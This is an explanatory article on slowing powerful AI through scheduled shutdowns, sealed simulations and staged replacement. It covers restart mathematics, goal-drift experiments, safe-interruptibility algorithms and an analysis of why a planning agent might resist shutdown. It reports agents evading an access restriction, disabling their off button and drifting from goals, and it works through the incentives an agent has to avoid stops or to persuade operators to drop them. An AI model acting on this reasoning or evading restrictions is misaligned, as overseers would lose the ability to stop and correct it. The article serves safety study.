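# Periodic Shutdown, Virtual-World Development and Staged Replacement of AI: Measures to Give People Time to Adjust

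## What are the three measures, and why would people need the time?

Periodic shutdown, virtual-world development and staged replacement are ways of slowing the arrival of powerful artificial intelligence (AI) to a pace that people can handle. They come from separate lines of work. Periodic shutdown applies while an AI system is running, virtual-world development applies before the system first has contact with the outside world, and staged replacement applies when its developers change it. None of them specifies what goals a system should have.

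Periodic shutdown means stopping an AI system on a schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong, much as some underground railways close for a few hours every night so that crews can walk the tracks. The measure delays the system, which cannot run past the next stop unless somebody starts it again. A restart from a known earlier state normally follows.

Virtual-world development means training and testing an AI in a simulated environment before it is allowed to act in the real world. Pilots similarly practise engine failures in a flight simulator, where a crash hurts nobody, before they carry passengers. Because the measure delays an AI's contact with the real world, a system may already be very capable by the time it can send a message, move money or operate a machine outside the simulation.

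Staged replacement means changing the components of an AI system one at a time, checking the system after each change and keeping a way to undo it. A component is any part that engineers can change separately, such as the model, its memory, its tools or a safety filter. An electrician rewiring an occupied house works similarly, testing each circuit before starting the next and leaving the old wiring in place until the new wiring works. Staged replacement limits the size of each change, but it may eventually replace every original component.

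### Machines that outpace their supervisors

The classic argument for needing such time comes from Norbert Wiener, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), he granted that people may in principle come to understand every element of a machine's behaviour, but he worried that they would do so too late. Machines already worked far faster than people over a limited range of operations, so people may not understand how a machine performs a task until long after it has finished, when their criticism changes nothing. The argument applies even if machines are no cleverer than their makers, because people may simply be too slow to act, like a driver who sees a wall but hits it before he can brake.

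He used checkers programs as an example. Some adjusted their play using the record of past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of play and training they could beat their programmers with tactics nobody had foreseen.

People rely on feedback to decide what to do, so an off switch does not help them if they lack the information to know when to use it. Wiener compared this position to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles work but the patient cannot stand because he cannot sense the position of his own body. When a machine handles data faster than its operators can follow, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

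A fixed schedule partly solves this problem, because nobody has to know the right moment to stop. If the factory closed on the first of every month for a stock count, the owner would see the glut within weeks. A schedule wouldn't help the driver, because the whole accident happens between two stops. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) cites a similar real case, the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden stock market fall to which rapid automated trading contributed. The usefulness of regular stops therefore depends on how much harm a system can do between them.

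Wiener himself drew a different lesson, that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interfere with had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. He also described a problem that virtual-world development also faces. Engineers could not train a learning machine for push-button war on real wars, so they would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

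Later proposals tried to keep interference possible. In 1991 the computer scientist Peter Turney mentioned wiping a machine's memory after each job, and in 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed creating advanced AI in isolated virtual worlds, where people could study it first. In 2015 Sotala and Yampolskiy surveyed responses to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that perform at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. They sorted the proposals into actions for society, constraints that people impose on a system from outside, and designs that are safe internally. They listed confinement, which includes sealed virtual worlds, among the most promising proposals for the medium term. For the long term, they instead listed systems that learn human values and systems with human-like architectures. They concluded that outside constraints may give people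 time with less advanced systems but fail against truly superintelligent ones, so how long the constraints stay useful depends on how fast the systems improve.

### How fast AI is changing

The mismatch of 1960, which concerned a machine at work, persists. AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps, are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates what advanced AI systems can do and what risks follow. Its best-known measurement concerns a different mismatch, between how fast developers produce more capable systems and how fast everybody else can respond.

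The measurement is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. For most of its tasks METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to work against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the human time *t*:

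P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

The numbers *a* and *b* differ from agent to agent. The horizon is the value of *t* at which the curve crosses 50%, where log *t* equals *a*/*b*. A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long it works unattended. The agent may well finish in less than two hours.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released early in 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the number literally. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test suite has few very long tasks, and the human completion times for many of those are estimates. Seven weeks earlier, she had forecast that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, and she already thought her software forecasts were much too conservative.

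Twelve hours is close to the limit of what METR can measure reliably. When METR added a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added far longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remained weaker at tasks that called for judgment than at coding.

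The trend is clearer than the latest measurement. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth may have accelerated since 2024. Newsroom America reports that the current doubling time on METR's original chart is about four months. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) cites similar growth for 2025, with the best systems' time horizon rising from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August. At that rate, it tripled in seven months, or doubled roughly every four and a half.

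To illustrate what such rates mean for slower processes, suppose that a software patch takes one month to reach most of the computers that need it, a professional retraining course takes one year, and a law takes two years from first draft to entry into force. While each process runs, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(process length / doubling time).

| Process | Assumed length | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
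|---|---|---|---|
| Software patch | 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| Professional retraining | 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| Law | 24 months | 64 times | 11 times |

The patch nearly keeps up with AI progress. By the time the law comes into force, AI can complete tasks many times longer than any its drafters had seen, even if AI improves at the older, slower rate.

A 64-fold longer horizon does not mean 64 times the ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR also cautions that its tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can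 check, and that its human times are those of capable newcomers, who are slower than people familiar with the project. Agents did worse on messier tasks. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a day's work in every job.

Company data show how large the gap between test results and ordinary work can be. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses records from inside Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. His estimate is about nine minutes for Google and, after his own adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI. METR's chart gives about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview at the same success rate. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-task figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's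 chart predict.

His case is strong on AI's current level of ability and weaker on its growth. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeeded in March on 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and by October on 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. At that modest reliability, the length of real research tasks that agents could manage more than doubled in seven months. Progress appears to have been slower at 80% reliability, which matters more to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

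The pace may also be rising. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. METR, however, was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

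### Time to notice, time to decide and time to adapt

People who ask for more time may need quite different things, and a delay can supply one of them without the others.

Time to notice is the period from when a system acquires an ability, or begins to go wrong, until someone who can act knows about it. A single time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, and METR does not cover every release. Its study of Anthropic took four researchers 11 weeks, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). That is more than half of a four-month doubling. Governments learn even more slowly. The International AI Safety Report, which is backed by 30 countries, first appeared in January 2025, and by October Bengio and colleagues had concluded that an annual report could not keep up and issued an interim update. Access matters as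 much as time, because if a company stops a system for a month but lets nobody examine it, outsiders notice nothing they would otherwise have missed.

Once the facts are known, people need time to decide what to do. Someone with the authority must choose whether to stop the system, restrict it or let it continue. Wiener used the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who has set a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. The boy can see the flood, but if he had to search his master's library for the right charm, he might drown before he found it. Rules for AI are also still being worked out. Mother Jones reports that requirements for independent audits are taking shape slowly through state laws, agreements with the White House and disputes in Congress, and until they exist the companies decide which evaluators to admit. Governments and companies can decide faster if they agree beforehand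 on what they will do when a given warning sign appears.

Adjustment time runs from when somebody notices what a new AI can do until people have defences, rules and skills that fit it. It includes deciding how to respond and then adapting, which is usually the longest stage because many people have to change what they do. Firms have to rework their procedures, security teams have to build defences, and workers have to learn other skills. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's argument that computers were already replacing workers faster than those workers could train for jobs that computers could not yet do.

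A nightly shutdown gives engineers a regular chance to inspect a system and decide whether to restart it, but one night is too short for people to retrain for their work. Months of development in a virtual world could give people enough time to adapt somewhat, provided that the developers tell those outside what is coming. Staged replacement instead reduces how much people have to adapt to at each step.

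## When does restarting an AI make it safer?

A restart makes a system safer if it clears something that builds up while the system runs and makes failure more likely. For example, closing a restaurant kitchen every night for cleaning makes a fire less likely because it removes the day's grease, but it doesn't fix a badly fitted gas pipe. The case for stopping an AI on a schedule depends on whether its faults are mostly the kind that a restart clears.

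### From stop to restart

If an AI agent has been checking a company's accounts since the morning, its next action depends partly on the model's weights, the numbers that training produced and that normally stay the same while the model is in use. It also depends on the context, the text the model is working from, which includes its instructions and a record of its earlier actions. Persistent state is anything outside the weights and context that survives a restart, such as memory files, stored notes, credentials and changes the agent has made in other systems.

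The operators first stop the agent. They let it finish or cancel its current task so that it does not, for example, leave a payment half made. Then they suspend its credentials and shut down any other programs it has started.

Next, the operators decide what to save and what to discard. Engineers often use checkpointing, which means saving a program's state at intervals so that after a crash it can resume from the last saved point instead of the beginning. In *Minimizing Completion Time of a Program by Checkpointing and Rejuvenation*, Garg, Huang and colleagues show how to combine checkpointing, to recover from failures, with clean restarts, to prevent them. This combination needs care with an AI agent, because restoring a checkpoint saved after the agent went wrong brings the problem back. The operators can keep a complete copy of the saved state for inspection and return only part of it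 to the agent.

While the system is stopped, people or other software compare what the agent did with what it was asked to do, and inspect the files and accounts it changed. The operators then reload a known version of the model and its instructions from a copy that the agent could not have altered. Finally, they return the agent's credentials, its task and any state they have chosen to keep, and let it resume. The weights normally don't change during use, so the restart mainly clears the context, and reloading brings back the same model with any faults in its weights.

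### Software that ages

Engineers were restarting healthy software long before AI agents. In *Software rejuvenation*, Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995) defined rejuvenation as gracefully ending an application and immediately restarting it in a clean internal state. For a server that has to run indefinitely, they advised doing this periodically when the server was least busy, which increased the service's overall availability.

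A program that runs for a long time can accumulate errors. For example, it may keep claiming memory without releasing it until none is left. *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation* (Dohi, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi) cites telephone billing software that eventually crashed or froze because of such errors. A restart clears the accumulated errors but doesn't fix the mistake in the code that causes them. Often that is the best anyone can do, because nobody can test complex software completely and the people who run it may not have the source code. The program is unavailable during a restart, but a planned interruption is normally less disruptive than a crash.

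Dohi and colleagues' most vivid example is the Patriot, an American air defence system. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation for the US Congress, traced the failure to how the system's computer handled time. The computer counted time in whole tenths of a second and converted this count to predict where a missile would appear next. The conversion was limited to 24 bits of precision, which caused an error that grew the longer the computer ran.

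| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in the area the radar searched (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of running, the radar searched the wrong place. The Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100 hours. A reboot took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so a crew that rebooted every eight hours would have lost about 0.3% of its operating time.

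Two weeks before the attack, on 11 February, Israeli data recorders showed that Patriots lost accuracy after eight hours of running. American commanders had decided against attaching recorders to their own Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly. Army officials released corrected software on 16 February, but they never worked out how long a Patriot could run before it became useless, because they assumed that nobody would run one for that long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Rebooting regularly would have protected the soldiers until then, if somebody had told the crew how often to do it.

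### How often to restart

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a system fails, given that it has not failed so far. Suppose this rate is zero just after each restart and rises steadily, reaching *a·t* after *t* hours. The operators restart the system every *T* hours. Each restart causes a loss of *c*, and each failure causes a loss of *F*.

Restarts then cost *c/T* per hour. The expected number of failures in one interval is the hazard rate added up from 0 to *T*, which is *a·T*²/2. Multiplying by *F* and dividing by *T* gives the cost of failures per hour, so the total loss per hour is:

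L(T) = c/T + F·a·T/2

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The slope of the total, −*c/T*² + *F·a*/2, is zero at the lowest point, which gives the best interval:

T = √(2c/(F·a))

The formula assumes that failures within one interval are rare and that the restart takes almost no time. For example, let *c* = 1, *F* = 1,000 and *a* = 0.00002 per hour squared.

| Hours between restarts | Cost of restarts per hour | Cost of failures per hour | Total loss per hour |
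|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The best interval between restarts is 10 hours. Restarting every hour is as wasteful as waiting 100 hours, but restarting every 5 or 20 hours wastes only a quarter more than the best interval. Operators who know roughly how fast the hazard rises can therefore choose a reasonable schedule.

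They do need to know that the hazard rate rises with time since the last restart. If it is a constant *h*, the loss per hour is *c/T* + *F·h*. The interval *T* then doesn't affect the loss from failures, so restarting only adds to the total. If the hazard rate falls over time, restarts cause more failures, because each one returns the system to its most dangerous period.

Dohi and colleagues prove a more general version of this condition. In their model, software moves from a robust state to a degraded one in which it can fail, and the countdown to a restart begins when it degrades. If the failure rate then rises over time, there may be a single best time to restart, depending on the costs. If the rate is constant or falling, it is best to restart either as soon as the software degrades or never. Restarting immediately requires detecting the degradation, and operators who can detect it have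 little need for a fixed schedule.

These calculations treat a failure as a single event with a fixed loss, like a crash. But an AI agent that has begun to falsify records may continue until somebody looks. Suppose such failures occur at a constant rate *h*, and each does damage *d* per hour until inspectors find and end it at the next stop. A failure that begins *t* hours into the interval does *d·(T − t)* of damage, and the average loss is *h·d·T*/2 per hour. This grows with *T* exactly as the loss from failures did in the first formula. With one failure per 1,000 hours and damage of 20 per hour, the best interval is again 10 hours. Regular stops can therefore be worthwhile even when the hazard rate is constant, but only if somebody uses them to inspect the system.

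### Does the risk grow while an AI runs?

Microsoft imposed an early limit of this kind in February 2023, soon after adding an AI chatbot to its search engine Bing. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could repeat itself, or users could provoke it into unhelpful answers in the wrong tone. Microsoft believed that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

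Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* announced a limit of five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply, with the context cleared after every session. The limit seemed likely to disrupt few conversations, since most people found their answer within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Users still complained, and Microsoft soon raised the limits to six and 60, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023) reported that the limits were 10 and 120 by 8 March, an increase Microsoft attributed to better engineering. The company gave no error rates for conversations of different lengths, so this is weak evidence about how the risk of errors rose as conversations got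 longer. It does suggest that session limits can compensate for a model's weaknesses until its developers improve it.

Later experiments tried to find the cause of such deterioration. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal. The agents managed a simulated share portfolio. In one version, an agent had instructions to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, but to pursue profit first until it met a financial target.

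The longer the agents pursued profit, the worse they were at returning to their main goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal even after 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Agents were more likely to leave the old shares unsold than to buy the wrong new ones.

Arike and colleagues then tested whether the length of the context alone caused the drift. They replaced the whole profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, and most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies. The agents seemed to be copying patterns in their own past behaviour, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers called this evidence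 only suggestive. If they are right, the danger comes from what has accumulated in the context, so a restart that keeps the same context would not remove it.

Newer models have less of this problem. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested models released up to late 2025 in the same simulation, sending them messages that urged them to abandon their goal. All except the older GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift over 30 rounds, so restarting them during that test would have gained little. Some still struggled when they had to change goals partway through.

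Agents can also fail without drifting. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) covers 10,664 runs in which agents attempted tasks of increasing length. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the results best fit a constant hazard rate, meaning the agent had the same chance of failing at every step. Restarts add overhead in such cases without preventing failures. In the other eight, performance fell more suddenly, and strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a critical length, much as the Patriot worked until its error grew too large. A restart just before that point could prevent many failures, but the rate of decline depended almost as much on the structure of the task as on the model, so operators could not safely use one restart interval for all models and tasks.

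Time-horizon data seem to offer a larger body of evidence. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that agents have a constant hazard rate per minute of the time a human would need for the task. Each agent would then have a half-life, as a radioactive atom does. He later changed his mind after an analysis by Hamilton, which fitted a more flexible curve:

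S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here *S(t)* is the chance of succeeding at a task of length *t*, and *s* sets the scale. The hazard rate rises if *κ* is above 1, stays constant if *κ* is 1 and falls if *κ* is below 1. Hamilton found *κ* values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that an agent's hazard rate probably falls during a task, which would be an argument against interrupting it.

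*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that a comparison across different tasks cannot show how the hazard changes within any one of them. Suppose that half of all tasks are hard, with a constant hazard rate of 1 per hour, and half are easy, with a constant rate of 0.1. The average starts at 0.55. After three hours nearly all attempts at hard tasks have failed, so most of the surviving attempts are at easy ones and the average has dropped to about 0.16, although neither rate has changed. Running the same task repeatedly can separate a change in the hazard within a task from a change in the mix of surviving attempts. Even then, "failure" in these data means not completing the task, and an agent may complete a task while doing serious harm.

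OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) comes closer to the harms that a restart is supposed to prevent. After giving some of its staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods, OpenAI found unwanted behaviour that its earlier tests had missed. One reason was that a longer run offers more opportunities for unwanted actions. That alone does not justify restarts, because ten runs of one hour offer as many opportunities as one run of ten hours.

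A model's persistence is a better reason to restart it. In one case the model spent an hour finding a way around a restriction on its access to the outside world, where earlier models had given up. Restarting it after half an hour, with no notes, would have made it begin again. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. That hazard does rise with running time, and restarting the model with a fresh copy of the instructions should lower it.

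OpenAI chose other remedies. It paused access to the model, trained it to remember instructions for longer and built a monitor that follows an entire session and can pause it when the model seems to be evading a restriction. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks. This evidence covers a short period and comes from OpenAI itself. A monitor leaves useful work undisturbed but can miss problems, so operators can also schedule shutdowns to stop the runs in which it does.

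### What a restart leaves behind

If a system loses everything every 10 hours, it can never finish a job that takes 15, so a company that wants such a job done has to let some information survive the restart. The limit may be acceptable in research. *Two paths to win the AGI transition*, a proposal for studying a very capable AI in a sealed simulation, recommends wiping the AI's memory often and using many short runs so that it cannot accumulate knowledge about its world. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite a similar suggestion by Armstrong and colleagues to reset an AI after each run. Armstrong and colleagues warned that this suits only certain kinds of system and that an AI could get around it in many ways.

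A restarted AI is usually given notes from its previous run, but these can restore part of what the reset removed. Menon and colleagues tested an extreme version by giving newer models the full record of a GPT-4o mini agent that had drifted from its goal for 30 rounds. Several models that had kept to the goal on their own continued the drift. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a harder test.

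In another experiment, the researchers changed an agent's instructions partway through but kept the record of its earlier work in its context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. Reloading the correct instructions may therefore fail to change an agent's goal if the old transcript is reloaded too. A short summary would presumably carry over less than a full transcript. The effect also differed considerably between share trading and a simulated emergency room.

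Clearing the context also does not undo the agent's past actions. In the harder test, several models identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the unsuitable shares they had inherited. A real agent might leave behind altered files, open accounts or programs set to run later. Inspectors have to look for these separately.

Suppose that, in the earlier worked example, notes and other persistent state preserve half of the accumulated risk, so each restart halves the system's effective age instead of setting it to zero. With a restart every 10 hours, the system eventually starts each run at an effective age of 10 hours and ends it at 20. Its average effective age is then 15 hours instead of five, which raises the loss from failures from 0.1 to 0.3 per hour and doubles the total loss from 0.2 to 0.4. The best interval falls to about six hours, which makes long tasks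 even harder to complete without notes.

Operators can limit the problem by choosing what carries over to the next run. They can take the task from the original instructions instead of the agent's summary, keep finished work that somebody has checked, discard the rest of the transcript and issue new credentials. The next run then has to repeat some of the work, which raises *c* in the formula and again lengthens the best interval between restarts.

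A more drastic proposal is to reset the weights as well. After a model had done a limited amount of work on a project, its developers would retrain all or part of it and give the unfinished project to the new version. This is meant to disrupt long plans. To bribe somebody, for instance, a model would have to make an offer, wait for an answer and respond, which it could not do if it had been replaced before the answer came. But the new version would need the project's context to continue the work, and the plan could survive in that context.

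Retraining would also be expensive. If it cost 100 times as much as the restart in the worked example, the best interval would grow from 10 hours to 100 and the lowest possible loss from 0.2 per hour to 2. For a large model, retraining actually costs far more than 100 times as much as a restart. If the weights have not changed during use, reloading a saved copy gives the same weights at almost no cost. Retraining could remove a fault that was already in the weights, but the same data and methods might well produce it again, and the developers would have to test each new version before they could treat it as known.

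## Will an AI accept being switched off again and again?

A restart schedule works only if the system stops when it should. An AI could learn to avoid stops after experiencing that they reduce its reward. By planning ahead, it could also foresee that loss and come to avoid stops before anyone has ever stopped it.

### Learning to avoid the off switch

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward for good results. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and an operator has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. If we ignore walking time, a trip outside earns 0.5 on average, which is less than sorting. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners value the outdoor work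 more and nobody programmed it to avoid the operator.

A learning system has the property of interruptibility if stopping it does not teach it to avoid further stops. Orseau and Armstrong's idea is to treat a stop as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. Their scheme has three parts:

- *I*(*h*), a number from 0 to 1, expresses whether to interrupt the agent after the history *h*, for example because an operator has sent a signal.
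- *θ* limits the chance that the interruption takes effect.
- *π*_INT is the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that the agent follows during an interruption, such as standing still.

If the agent's ordinary policy is *π*, the chance that it takes action *a* is:

INT(π)(a | h) = θ·I(h)·π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ·I(h))·π(a | h)

The agent is safely interruptible if its ordinary policy eventually becomes as good as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether this happens depends on how it learns. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table of values *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimate the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, Q-learning updates the table as follows:

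Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)]

Here *r* is the reward, *s′* is the new state, *α* sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and *γ* reduces the weight of later rewards. The maximum covers every action *a′* that the agent could take next. Sarsa instead uses the action *a′* that the agent really does take next:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·Q(s′, a′)]

Suppose the robot has just gone outside. Its table gives carrying a box a value of 1 and standing still a value of 0, but an operator makes it stand still. Q-learning still uses the 1 to update the value of going outside, because carrying a box was the best available action. Sarsa uses the 0, so its value for going outside falls after enough rainy days. Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa by drawing *a′* from the agent's ordinary policy even when an interruption forces a different action. They prove that Q-learning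 and this corrected version, Safe-Sarsa, are both safely interruptible under standard assumptions.

The proof concerns what happens after unlimited experience, during which the agent must keep trying every action in every state, so interruptions must sometimes fail. One schedule that satisfies the proof sets the probability that an interruption works at *θ* = 1 − *c*/log *t*, where *t* is the number of steps so far and *c* is between 0 and 1. If *c* is 1, the off switch still fails about 14% of the time at step 1,000 and 7% at step one million. A smaller *c* makes the switch more reliable but slows learning in the states where people use it. This trade-off matters less after training, because engineers can then interrupt a policy that no longer changes.

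Orseau and Armstrong extended a weaker form of the result to an idealised agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic computable environment. They did not settle whether the result holds for policy search, which adjusts an agent's behaviour directly instead of through a table of values. Developers commonly use such methods to train language models, so the proof offers little assurance about today's AI agents.

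Orseau and Armstrong also left open the case that matters most for periodic shutdown, a stop "every night at 2am for one hour". The agent should prepare for this stop as well as accept it, for example by putting down a heavy box at 1:59. But an agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it again has no reason to prepare. They thought scheduled stops might need a completely different solution.

### Moving the agent into a simulation

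Another approach hides the loss from the agent. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) proposes a design in which pressing the button halts the robot's body and lets the operator steer it. At the same moment, software replaces the robot's sensor signals with signals from a simulated copy of its surroundings and redirects the agent's commands to a simulated robot. The agent continues to work and earn reward in the simulation, so it loses nothing by being interrupted.

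Returning the agent to its body is harder. The operator may have moved the body away from its work, and walking it back would reduce the agent's reward. The software therefore runs two copies of the agent. One walks the body back without learning, while the other keeps working and learning in the simulation. Once the body reaches a state with the highest reward the agent has ever received, the software transfers what the simulated copy has learned to the body and ends the simulation.

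Riedl and Harrison tested this in a grid world, a small board on which the agent earned 10 points per step on one square and lost 1 point per step anywhere else. A simulated person walked around the board and sometimes pressed a button that let them move the agent off its square. The agent could go to the button and disable it. Training lasted 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each.

| Condition | Points per trial | Did the agent disable the button? |
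|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Simulation with two-stage return | 9,967 | No |
| Simulation with immediate return | 9,758 | No |

The agent that was not interrupted until after training lost over 40% of its points but left the button alone, because it was no longer learning. The agent that was interrupted during training gave up 22 points to disable the button and then worked undisturbed. With the simulation and the two-stage return, the agent got the maximum score even though its body spent 263 steps of a trial away from its work, so some of those points were for work it did only in the simulation. Immediate return was less safe than the table suggests. When Riedl and Harrison moved the button and removed the penalty for leaving the square, the agent disabled the button every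 time.

This agent used Q-learning, which Orseau and Armstrong had proved safe. Their proof probably doesn't cover this case because it treats an interruption as an action forced on the agent, whereas here an outside force moved the agent to another square and the algorithm recorded the loss as a fact about its world. The guarantee therefore depends on both the algorithm and how engineers build the interruption.

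Riedl and Harrison did not prove that their method always works, and a grid world is far easier to copy than a real street. The simulated task must also be as hard as the real one, because an agent that received more reward in the simulation might learn to seek interruptions. The method offers no protection if the agent can inspect and change its own code. A more basic drawback for periodic shutdown is that the method stops only the body. The agent keeps running, so it never gets the clean state a restart is meant to provide.

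### Why a planner might resist

A system that plans can act to prevent a shutdown even if it would not experience the shutdown. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a machine that has to fetch coffee. If somebody switches it off on the way, there will be no coffee, so its goal gives it a reason to disable the switch. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) traces this argument to a 2008 paper in which Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a system reasons to keep running, gather resources, become more efficient and protect the goal from changes.

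The argument requires a system that pursues a goal fairly consistently, can foresee the shutdown and has some means of preventing it. The system does not need a survival instinct. What happens after the shutdown also matters.

Suppose an agent produces 1 unit of value for every hour it runs, and counts each hour as worth 0.9999 of the hour before. If it ran forever, the total would be 1/(1 − 0.9999), or 10,000 units. If it pauses for an hour now and is certain to restart, it loses 1 unit, or 0.01% of the total, while if it is deleted it loses all 10,000. For an impatient agent that counts each hour as worth only 0.9 of the one before, the total is 10 units, so it loses 10% from the same pause.

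If the operators delete any agent they catch resisting, the patient agent has a lot to lose, so avoiding tonight's pause is worth the risk only if its chance of getting caught is below about 1 in 10,000. The threat doesn't deter an agent that expects to be deleted anyway.

Stopping for one hour every night removes 1/24 of everything the agent could produce, or about 417 units, so ending the schedule is worth roughly 400 times as much to the agent as skipping one stop. A patient agent might therefore accept each stop but still try to convince its operators that they no longer need a schedule.

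The restart also has to be nearly certain. If one stop in 1,000 were permanent, the agent would lose another 10 units per stop on average, ten times what it loses from the pause itself. Over a year of nightly stops, it would have a 31% chance of never restarting.

A pause may set an agent back much more if its goal has a deadline. An hour's stop could ruin a trade that has to go through by midnight. Inspections create a worse problem, because the agent resumes only if it passes. If inspectors are going to find falsified records and replace the agent with one that has a different goal, the original agent loses about as much as it would from deletion. The systems that people most need to inspect may therefore have the strongest reason to resist shutdown.

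### Removing the reason to resist

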